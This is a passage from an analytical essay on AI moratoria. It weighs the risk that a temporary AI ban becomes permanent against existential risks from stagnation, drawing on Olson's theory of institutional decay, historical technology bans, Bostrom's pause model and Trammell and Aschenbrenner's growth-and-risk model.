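In these cases, much of the recovery came through contact with people elsewhere who had kept or developed what the society lacked. Even the rise of Western Europe depended partly on one society being able to continue from where another had slowed down. *Urbanization, citizenship and economic growth in the long run* describes a widely held view that progress passed through a succession of commercial societies, from northern Italy and the Low Countries to Britain.

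A world that stagnated all at once would have no such neighbour. Suppose three societies each have an even chance of stagnating in some period. The chance that all three stagnate together is one in eight if their fortunes are independent, and one in two if they share the same institutions and values. The past was somewhere in between. *New Patterns* (Goldstone, 2010) reviews the historian Victor Lieberman's case that states from France to Burma rose and fell in similar rhythms, so Eurasian societies were never fully independent.

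MacAskill has written of a "single global culture", and Crooked Timber points out how badly this could turn out. Chinese philosophy was most inventive during the Warring States period, when no empire could impose one set of ideas. But political division can also do great harm. The notes to What We Owe The Future mention the Chinese wars of AD 184–280 as possibly among the deadliest ever, relative to the world's population then. And contact with outsiders did not rescue the Tasmanians, most of whom died from violence and disease after the British settled the island in 1803.

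A worldwide ban on AI would not by itself create a single culture. Countries would still compete over medicines, crops and energy, and one that reformed its institutions could still show the others what was possible. But no outsider would have the banned technology unless the ban had already failed. Supporters of a long deferral therefore have a difficult balance to strike, because strong rivalry between states will tempt somebody to break the agreement, while rivalry weak enough to make the agreement safe may leave nobody with a reason to restart AI development.

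A modern society has two advantages that Song China and post-Roman Britain lacked. It keeps printed and digital records in thousands of places, so no single invasion could destroy them all, and people who wanted to resume AI research after a century could read the earlier papers. A modern society also knows that sustained growth is possible and roughly how it happened.

Written records alone might not be enough to preserve a technology. In the 1980s, American factories made a material code-named Fogbank for nuclear warheads. When officials needed more of it in the 2000s, they had few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Engineers eventually made it again, but the work took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Written knowledge seems to turn a permanent loss into a delay, provided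 someone still has the money and motive to recover the technology.

### The limits of a small sample

These four cases don't give a reliable base rate, such as one long stagnation per civilization, because people chose to study them for having stagnated. A fair count would need a list of every society that might have stagnated, including those that slowed for fifty years and recovered before anyone named the episode. Four cases would be a small sample even if drawn at random, and these are not fully independent, since the Roman West recovered partly with the help of Islamic science.

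The base rate of stagnation also depends on the definition. If stagnation means growth close to zero by modern standards, almost all of history before 1800 qualifies, and the base rate is close to 100%. If only the industrial era counts, there have been no worldwide stagnations in about two centuries. That record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were one in three per century, as MacAskill once estimated for this century, two centuries without a stagnation would still happen 44% of the time.

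These cases offer even less evidence for deciding whether to defer a technology. The end of the Chinese voyages is the only one here in which a government deliberately stopped doing something it knew how to do, and it had no plan to resume.

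## How institutions decay and temporary bans become permanent

Unlike the Ming court, a government that defers AI would presumably have a plan to resume, but it would have to carry out that plan years later, through institutions that had since changed. The best-known theory of how institutions decay is Mancur Olson's, in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982).

### Why interest groups accumulate

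Olson started from a problem he had described in 1965. If a lobby wins a tariff on steel, every steel producer gains, even those that paid nothing for the lobbying, so each would rather let the others pay. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman 2007), a review of research on the theory, gives the reasons this is worse for large groups. In a small group, members can see who isn't contributing, and one of them may gain enough to pay for everything alone. A large group has to offer its members something extra, such as cheap insurance, or punish people who stay out. Ten steel companies can therefore organize easily, while the millions of people who buy steel products hardly ever do.

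The same reasoning explains what groups ask for. A group that earns 1% of national income pays the full cost of campaigning for a policy that makes the whole country richer, but gets only about 1% of the benefit. If it campaigns for a subsidy instead, it gets the whole subsidy and bears about 1% of the harm, so it can benefit even if the country loses nearly 100 times what the group gains. Olson expected groups that include much of society to behave better, because they bear most of the harm themselves.

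Interest groups form slowly but rarely disband, so they accumulate in a country with stable borders and no upheavals. They especially hinder new technology. A union may block a machine that does its members' work, and established firms may lobby for rules that newcomers can't meet. These groups also need their members to agree before they act, so they can be slow to accept even a change that would help them.

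War, revolution or foreign occupation can destroy these groups. According to Heckelman, Olson therefore expected the fastest growth after a recent upheaval, if people expect stability to follow. This is awkward for supporters of a long reflection, because Olson expected the most sclerosis under centuries of peace within unchanged borders. But he predicted slower growth rather than stagnation, and Econlib's biography of Olson describes an economy that "may not literally stagnate".

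### Olson's evidence and later tests

Olson's main example was the contrast between Britain and the countries that lost the Second World War. Dictatorship and occupation had broken up the old interest groups in Germany and Japan, while Britain's had survived. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person grew about 8% a year in Japan, 5% in West Germany and 2.4% in Britain between 1950 and 1973.

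Switzerland is an obvious exception, since it has been stable and rich for a very long time. In *How rich countries die*, Greenspun (2009) reports Olson's explanation that the Swiss constitution makes it very hard to pass new laws, so lobbies seldom get what they want. That may be true, but a theory with an explanation for each exception is difficult to test.

The larger problem is that Germany and Japan had skilled workers, ruined factories and American methods to copy, so they would probably have grown fast anyway. Kenworthy (2009), in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?*, adjusted for such catch-up growth and found no sign of Olson's pattern in the growth of 20 rich countries since 1973. Britain also reformed without being conquered. The strikes of 1978–79 helped elect Margaret Thatcher, who removed much of the old order by ordinary legislation.

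Olson also compared the American states. He measured a state's age from the date it joined the Union or, for the former Confederacy, from the end of the Civil War, after which he thought its institutions had been rebuilt. Older states had more union members and slower growth. The difference in growth may also be explained by poorer states catching up with richer ones. *Explaining differences in state growth* found no effect of age, and found that a state's initial income alone accounted for most of the differences in growth.

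Oates and Wallis, in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, studied US states through the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older ones grew more slowly. Only one version of their analysis supported Olson's theory, and it assumed that everyone who moved between states did so for reasons the theory predicts. Migration west supports the theory if people moved because western economies were less sclerotic, but not if they moved for land or sunshine, and the data can't easily separate the two.

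Gray and Lowery objected in *Interest Group Politics and Economic Growth in the U.S. States* (1988) that Olson's design could not distinguish cause from effect. When they measured interest groups more thoroughly, they found effects quite different from those he predicted. Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen replied in *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth* (1989) that Gray and Lowery's model had also left out important causes of growth.

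International comparisons give the theory more support. Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, counted interest groups in 86 countries and found that having more groups was associated with slower growth in both capital and productivity. Coates and Heckelman (2003), in *Interest Groups and Investment*, studied 42 countries and found that groups reduced investment in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, but not elsewhere. However, counting groups treats them all alike, even though some are useful. Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, argue that associations can improve economic performance. German business chambers, for example, help run the country's apprenticeships.

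Heckelman, who co-wrote two of the favourable studies above, reviewed more than 50 works and concluded that they supported the theory "generally but certainly not universally". In *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, Hager (2020) combined the conflicting results statistically and suggested that the theory is too complex for this kind of test. I think interest groups probably slow growth somewhat in rich, stable countries, but none of these studies comes close to showing that they could stop it. The American evidence is the weakest, though it is the least affected by other differences between countries.

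### The interests that a ban creates

Whatever sclerosis exists would develop even without a ban on AI, but a ban would add some new interest groups. An agency would have to inspect data centres and chip factories, and its staff would owe their jobs to the danger they guarded against. Professions whose work AI could do would also have a reason to keep it out. Both groups would be small enough to organize. Many of those who would gain from lifting the ban could not easily do the same, because they will one day have diseases that AI might help cure but don't know it yet.

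Officials would also have a stronger incentive to refuse systems than to approve them. They would be blamed if a system they approved caused a disaster, but nobody would know if one they refused would have saved a million lives.

At first, AI companies would push hard to lift a ban. They are few, rich and well organized, which in Olson's theory makes them a very effective lobby. A long ban would weaken that lobby as firms moved into other businesses and researchers retrained or retired. Nearly all of it would remain after one year but very little after thirty, so a ban probably becomes harder to lift the longer it lasts, even if the evidence on safety improves.

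A worldwide ban would also remove the fear of falling behind. Hanson thinks societies tolerate competition partly because they expect to lose out if they don't adopt innovations that others do. A reader of his blog objected that small countries such as Iceland are very liberal, although giant illiberal ones, such as the Soviet Union, innovated far more in total. This is a good objection to a general link between innovation and freedom, but it matters less for a single banned technology, because a country that sees no rival using the technology has one less reason to want it back.

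### How earlier restraints ended

Scientists and governments have held back particular technologies and practices many times. The outcomes differ a great deal.

| Restraint | Start | Condition for lifting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Safety rules took its place in February 1975 |
| New reactors in California | 1976 | Federal approval of a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste | No permanent repository after 50 years |
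| New reactors in Sweden | 1980 | None | Parliament voted to allow replacements in 2010 |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | A review of whale stocks by 1990 | Still in force |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 onwards | Usually none | Still in force in many countries |
| US funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | A new policy for reviewing them | Lifted in December 2017 |
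| Heritable genome editing | December 2015 | Safety and broad social consensus | No general lifting, and one breach announced in 2018 |

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. At a conference at Asilomar in California seven months later, scientists agreed to resume most of this work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982, patients were injecting human insulin made by modified bacteria.

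This pause ended quickly because the people who had stopped wanted to start again, had the authority to do so and could meet the condition through their own work. It left behind an NIH committee, set up in 1974 to advise on the risks, that was still reviewing gene therapy trials more than forty years later. The committee regulated the research but did not prolong the ban.

California can't meet its condition on its own, because the state can't approve a national waste repository and the people who would have to accept one nearby have good reason to resist. Wisconsin and Kentucky passed similar laws in the 1980s and dropped the condition in 2016 and 2017 because opinion had changed, although there was still no repository. Sweden's reversal took about as long. Its voters chose in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and from 1987 to 2006 it was illegal even to draw up plans for a new reactor. Concern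 about climate change later gave politicians a reason to reverse the policy.

Most of the United States never banned reactors, but costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made matters worse. Utilities ordered no reactors for about thirty years after 1978, and by the time they tried again, much of the experience of building them had been lost. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the first estimate, although an unfamiliar design was partly responsible.

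The long absence of human cloning is weak evidence that temporary bans become permanent, because a ban on something few people want can last indefinitely without any institution working to preserve it. Many countries banned the cloning of people after the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, and hardly anyone has campaigned to lift those bans. Infertile couples have other treatments, and cloned animals often have serious defects.

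Demand is greater for heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants inherit. An international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to proceed without proof of safety and "broad societal consensus", but nobody has said how to recognise such a consensus. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019, a group of scientists and ethicists proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years. In 2025, after that period had passed, three gene therapy organizations called for ten more years.

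The clearest case of a temporary ban becoming permanent is whaling, although it concerns an industry and not a new technology. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to set all commercial catches to zero and to reconsider by 1990, after studying how many whales remained. Its scientists devised a cautious method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to set a commercial quota. By 1994 many member countries opposed killing any whales, and setting new quotas requires three-quarters of the votes. Japan left the Commission in 2019. Supporters of the ban consider it a great success, but the reason for keeping it is no longer the one given when it was adopted.

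A long ban on superintelligence would probably resemble the whaling ban more than Asilomar. It would need an international body, and many people would come to see the technology as wrong in itself. But the potential profits from AI are vastly greater than those from whale meat, so more countries would have a reason to leave.

### Bostrom's short, late pause

Bostrom argues for a pause that would be too short for most of this to happen. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

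Waiting can still be worthwhile if research makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The best delay in years is

*t\* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a delay of about nine years. If research removes half of it each year, the delay is about four years, because the work is soon done. If it removes only 1% a year, waiting isn't worth it at all.

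The delays are short because one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would replace that death rate with the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1% a year before the launch and zero afterwards, the nine-year delay becomes about 38 years, long enough for a generation of AI researchers to retire. The people with the best reasons to want a long pause therefore also have the most to fear from a temporary pause becoming permanent.

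Bostrom also uses his more detailed model to consider when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system in front of them. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower for several more years, after which little would improve. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It relies on developers being able to build and test the system without losing control of it, which is much of what Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

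He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when one would do more good. Work could move to less careful countries, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly and dangerously when it ends.

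That last danger arises only if the pause ends. Bostrom also suggests how a brief moratorium could become what he calls a "permaban" without anyone intending it. Leaders may think "not today" each time a date for launching superintelligence arrives, just as a swimmer who means to get into cold water can keep deciding to wait another minute. The same could happen even if leaders never change their minds. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

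Competition would normally prevent a pause from becoming permanent, so the risk depends on who is pausing. A company that leads its rivals can pause only until one of them catches up, which Bostrom thinks would currently take months. A government can pause for longer, especially if it acts because of a popular movement that has stigmatized superintelligence. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

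In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole analysis. Bostrom counts only the well-being of people now alive, and Häggström thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which readers take away a bold recommendation that Bostrom can later describe as just a calculation. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

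Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from others of his focus on existing people. He says this focus is only part of ethics, and compares it to one faction in a "moral parliament". He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. That is true, but few governments or voters are indifferent to human extinction, and his formula gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths of people alive at the time. His answers also don't address the complaint about consent.

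### One or two years, or several decades

The pauses that people in the AI industry discuss are short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of an "extra year or two". Häggström had attacked an earlier Amodei essay for insisting that there was no alternative to pushing ahead. An open letter of March 2023, signed by thousands of people, asked for a pause of at least six months on training the most powerful systems. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, however, has no end date.

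A pause of a year or two is far too short for Olson's mechanism to take effect. Germany and Japan grew quickly for more than two decades after the war, and the differences he saw between American states had taken a century or more to develop. The nuclear industry lost its experience in building reactors over about thirty years. A two-year pause would also leave nearly all the researchers, companies and records in place, so on its own it would add almost nothing to the risk of stagnation.

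Laws can become entrenched much sooner, because they only need to be renewed. A two-year ban would need 49 renewals to last a century. If each had a 90% chance of passing, the ban would have a 0.6% chance of lasting that long. At 98%, the chance would be 37%. Nobody knows the real chance of renewal, and it would probably rise as the lobby for lifting the ban weakened. But the calculation suggests that the renewal process is the most important feature of a short pause.

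### Expiry dates and conditions for lifting

The usual safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators vote to keep it. Sometimes this works. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA work for three months, and then for three more while a panel of residents studied it. The panel recommended letting the work resume with extra precautions, and the city did so in early 1977.

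Temporary measures often outlast their deadlines. In 1998, Congress declared a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 that were due to expire. Italy's moratorium on new nuclear plants should have ended in 1993, but the government let it continue.

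The closest parallel to an AI ban may be a clause in the US budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable genome editing. It expires every year, and Congress has renewed it each time since 2015. In 2019 a House committee left it out of a draft but put it back within weeks. The clause also blocks a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria to prevent inherited disease, which Britain has allowed since 2015. Renewing a clause inside a huge budget bill takes no separate vote, so members of Congress can keep it without having to defend it.

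These well-known laws aren't a random sample, but they fit a pattern in which an expiry date matters when a strong group wants the law to lapse and renewal requires an open vote that might fail. An expiry date would therefore be most useful early in an AI pause, while the companies were still powerful, and a long first term would waste much of that advantage.

Compulsory reviews can also help, by identifying the part of a ban that people no longer want so that it can be lifted without ending the rest. Australia banned human cloning in 2002 and required an independent review within a few years. The review recommended allowing scientists to clone embryos for research, and parliament agreed in 2006 but kept the ban on cloned babies.

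The other safeguard is to say in advance what would end the ban. The American pause on funding dangerous virus experiments ended after three years because its condition was a new review policy, which the government could write itself. Conditions that need wide agreement are much harder to meet. An October 2025 statement organized by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This resembles the condition for genome editing, which nobody has met in more than ten years. A vote could at least measure whether Häggström's majority exists, though he would presumably be content if the answer stayed no for a long time.

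Technical tests would give a clearer condition for lifting a ban. In one of Bostrom's models, officials test a system each time research has cut its risk by a fifth, and launch when the results look good enough. The average outcome is better than with no tests, but the tests can mostly distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, and can't reliably distinguish a 10% chance of catastrophe from a 20% one. If the ban could be lifted only when the risk was below 1%, tests like these could never show that a system qualified, and a cautious agency could keep the ban forever while following its rules exactly.

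An expiry date also weakens a ban while it lasts, because companies can stockpile chips and prepare to start racing the day it ends. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone won't accept a ban that lapses on schedule whether or not AI has become any safer. They might accept one that continues only if, say, 60% of the member countries vote for it every five years. By contrast, a minority of just over a quarter can keep the whaling ban in place.

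The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, partly because countries such as West Germany and Italy didn't want to give up nuclear weapons forever. In 1995, its members could have chosen another fixed period, but they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. Most governments still think this was the right decision.

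## Whether a civilization that stands still is safe

If a ban on AI became permanent, and no other field made up for it, people would go on living with roughly today's technology and today's dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that a standstill isn't safe if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest total existential risk is typically above zero and may be high. Other economists had mostly compared risky growth with a perfectly safe standstill. An early draft, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, concluded that even a short stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future (Aschenbrenner, 2020).

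### Time spent at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the model in full in an earlier version of the paper. In its simplest form, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level has dangerous features, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protective ones, such as quick vaccine development, and δ(A) is the net result. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives cumulative risk, X. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is then

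*survival = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt*

At a steady 0.1% a year, X reaches 0.1 after a century, and e^(−0.1) is about 90%.

This integral adds up risk year by year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rewrite it to add up risk level by level:

*X = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA*

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time the world spends at each level. Suppose the world has to cross a stretch of technology where the hazard is 0.2% a year. Crossing it in 50 years adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard X, and crossing it in 25 years adds 0.05. People in the faster world would reach the dangerous stretch sooner and might blame the speed for the rise in hazard, even though their total risk would be lower.

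A temporary speed-up makes no difference if later levels never become safe enough, because X is then infinite and a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. In this model, faster progress either lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged.

If technology stops advancing, δ stays at some positive value forever, X grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard was probably lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and the early years of biotechnology again. If the shock kept recurring, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

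The mathematics is right, but a low hazard can take a very long time to destroy a civilization. At 0.1% a century, the chance of survival takes about 69,000 years to fall to one half. The model also treats the hazard as fixed once technology is fixed, but people can often make old technology safer. Governments have cut the world's nuclear arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through political decisions. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s with improved versions of a vaccine from 1796.

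Gains of this kind could save a stagnant civilization, but only if they continued. If X rose by 0.1 in the first century and half as much in each century after that, it would never exceed 0.2, and the chance of surviving forever would be about 82%. A civilization that cut its hazard tenfold and then stopped improving would last about ten times longer, but its chance of survival would still fall toward zero.

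### Wealth and spending on safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect that later levels of technology will be safer, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument does. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up a larger share of their income for safety.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as a "pivot to safety" and cites the growing share of spending that goes to health as a sign of it. Health spending is weak support for the argument, because a patient who pays for an operation gets most of the benefit, while someone who pays to prevent human extinction gets only a tiny share. The growth in clean energy research, which the paper also mentions, is a better parallel.

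In the fuller model, the hazard rate is

*δ = d · A^a · c^b*

where d is a constant and c is the share of potential income that people consume. The rest goes on safety, either as spending, for example on detecting pandemics, or as income people forgo by banning dangerous methods of production. Because a is above zero, new technology is dangerous if policy doesn't change. Because b is larger than a, a society that held its consumption constant and put all further gains into safety could always reduce the hazard.

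A planner then chooses c at every date to make people as well off as possible, giving less weight to the future than to the present. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Beyond a certain level of wealth, safety spending begins and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed the same path as countries grew richer. If people expect growth to speed up, the hazard falls immediately, because people with a better future have more to lose. By the same reasoning, people who expected centuries of stagnation might take fewer precautions.

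The hazard falls fast enough for long-term survival only if extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly, at a rate γ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 2049. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

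Under the same parameters, if technology and policy stay as they are today, the risk over the next century is about 10%, compared with about 14% in the growing world, which has to pass through the peak in risk. Total risk in the stagnant world exceeds that in the growing world only after about 280 years (calculated from the paper's parameters).

This supports a comment in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, which suggests that stagnation might be better if risk is low today but will peak at a high level later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, likewise accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. But a civilization that stops for a century and then resumes still faces the peak, so the pause helps only if people use it to lower the peak.

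Very slow growth can be as dangerous in this model as no growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if technology grows as a power of time, t^k, humanity can survive only if k is above a threshold, which is 5 with their parameters. In Jones's growth model, a constant number of researchers and a β of 3 give a k of only one third. Catastrophe would then be inevitable even if technology kept improving forever. Nobody can test whether the hazard follows this simple formula over thousands of years, so the exact threshold means little. But the simulation that gives a 65% chance of survival assumes that growth stays at 2% a year forever, and the evidence on research and population suggests that this is unlikely without AI or something like it.

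### Thorstad's objection and other criticisms

In Aschenbrenner's original model, the hazard rose with consumption and fell with the production of safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that the main risks come from technology, not consumption. Consumption contributes to climate change and resource depletion, but it has little to do with engineered pathogens or hostile AI, which most people who study existential risk consider more dangerous. The distinction matters because a society can cut its consumption more easily than it can forget how to make a virus.

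Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticizing an earlier draft, and that the current model is robust to his objection. Technology does raise the hazard directly in the current model, but they still assume that b is larger than a, so a rich enough society can always buy more safety. Thorstad also complained that people who believe in a time of perils had mostly asserted that it would end, without giving strong reasons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do give a reason, but it depends on b being larger than a, and there is no good evidence on what it costs to make a civilization safe from technologies that don't exist yet.

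*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, the last of three forum posts about the 2020 model, questions whether nuclear weapons behave like a consumption good and considers what would happen if risk depended on how fast technology changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since added a version of that case. The post also points out that the 2020 model relied on the population growing exponentially forever. The later versions drop this assumption but take steady technological growth as given, so they don't explain where that growth would come from as the population shrinks.

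A more damaging criticism is of the assumption that a single planner makes the decisions. According to a comment in the thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Between 1950 and 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer while building tens of thousands of warheads, which a single planner would never have done.

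Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. Rivalry between states has been severe and lasting for most of history. But countries that could enforce a worldwide ban on AI for a century would have had to control some of that rivalry, which should also make nuclear war less likely.

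### Risk from new experiments

State risk is only part of the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk with a hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress and ζ sets how steeply the hazard rises with that speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time that a given advance takes, so it multiplies the total transition risk of that advance by 2^(ζ−1).

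If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. Ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of ending the world carry a total risk of about 9.6%, whether scientists do them over ten years or a hundred. Doing them faster only brings the danger forward. Charles Jones made the same assumption in a 2016 model in which he compared research to Russian roulette. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. This might happen if researchers in a hurry start the second experiment before learning anything from the first. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by about 30%.

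Safety policy can make speed less dangerous, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. A network that tests wastewater for new viruses protects against ten laboratories as effectively as against one, so it is cheaper to run it for a few years of intense research than for decades of slow research. In the model, a brief speed-up lowers total transition risk if the planner is already spending on safety and ζ is below 1 + b/(γ−1), which is 5 with the parameters of the earlier simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model exaggerates this effect, because some precautions, such as protective equipment, have to be bought separately for every laboratory.

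If transition risk were the only danger, the safest policy would be to stop all research. With state risk as well, it can't be. In a simple example where ζ is 2, with h for the yearly state risk and k·g² for the yearly transition risk at speed g, each unit of progress carries a total risk of

*h/g + k·g*

State risk falls as progress speeds up, and transition risk rises. Total risk is lowest at the speed g = √(h/k), which is above zero whenever h is. If transition risk at the current speed is four times as high as state risk, the safest speed is half the current one.

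A passage from the 2025 version, quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM, makes the more general point that the safest growth rate may be finite but is positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This claim goes well beyond the result, because the safest rate may be positive but still much lower than today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their argument is no reason to oppose regulation of risky technologies. In their model, one of the main ways growth makes people safer is by leading to strict regulation sooner.

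### Holding back a single technology

The result about speed applies to technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it doesn't cover changes that affect only some technologies. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more to prevent pandemics than speeding or slowing all research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also distinguishes the speed of technology from its direction.

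They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1+t)², because policies and tools improve with time however fast the dangerous technology advances. If that technology grows as the square root of 1+t, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Supporters of deferral have something like this in mind when they hope safety research will continue while AI development waits.

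Holding back one technology can also make people rely more on others. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth, but that other industries kept growth and innovation going. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that demand for electricity kept growing, so blocking nuclear plants led to more coal use. A ban on advanced AI would similarly leave people looking for other ways to do the same work, some of which could be dangerous.

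### The break-even rule for a limited wait

A deferral that ends is much less dangerous than a permanent one. A wait of T years at a constant hazard δ adds only δT to X. People may be able to make the later transition safer, which could offset this increase.

Let p₀ be the chance of an existential catastrophe if people launch the technology now, p₁ the chance if they launch it after waiting, and q the chance of a catastrophe during the wait. Waiting improves the odds of survival if

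*(1 − q)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀*

When all three risks are small, this means roughly that p₀ − p₁ must exceed q, so waiting is worthwhile if it cuts transition risk by more than the state risk that accumulates in the meantime. Bostrom's optimal pause is based on a similar test for the lives of people now alive, which makes each year of waiting much harder to justify.

The table gives the state risk for waits of different lengths. The last two columns show how low the transition risk must be after a 100-year wait to make the wait worthwhile. All the figures come from arithmetic.

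| State risk per century | 10-year wait | 100-year wait | 1,000-year wait | Needed if transition risk is 5% today | Needed if it is 20% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | below 4.9% | below 19.9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | below 4.0% | below 19.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 65% | impossible | below 11.1% |

At the two lower hazards, a small improvement in safety is enough to offset the risk of waiting even a century. At 10% a century, which is about the rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a 20% transition risk would have to fall by nearly half to offset the risk of waiting that long. If the transition risk starts at 5%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

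The value of q should include only the state risk that the technology would have removed. If superintelligent AI would do nothing to prevent nuclear war, the risk of nuclear war is the same whether people wait or not. The table therefore makes waiting look worse than it is, unless the new technology would make civilization almost completely safe.

Ignoring the chance that a ban never ends makes waiting look better than it is. Suppose a century's wait would cut transition risk from 20% to 10%, with 1% state risk during the wait. If a permanent ban counts as a total loss, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of one is below about 10%. With 10% state risk, that limit drops to about 1%. Counting a permanent ban as a total loss is harsh, since later generations might change their minds or make their old technology safe. Even so, for a long wait, the chance that the ban never ends may matter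 more than the hazards people face while it lasts.

How much a delay would reduce transition risk depends on how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this for an AI company that can delay each stage of development by at most a year. In one scenario, the company does safety research first and then develops AI along its normal path, and the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 8%. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the research is much less effective than the scenario assumes, the same delay achieves much less.

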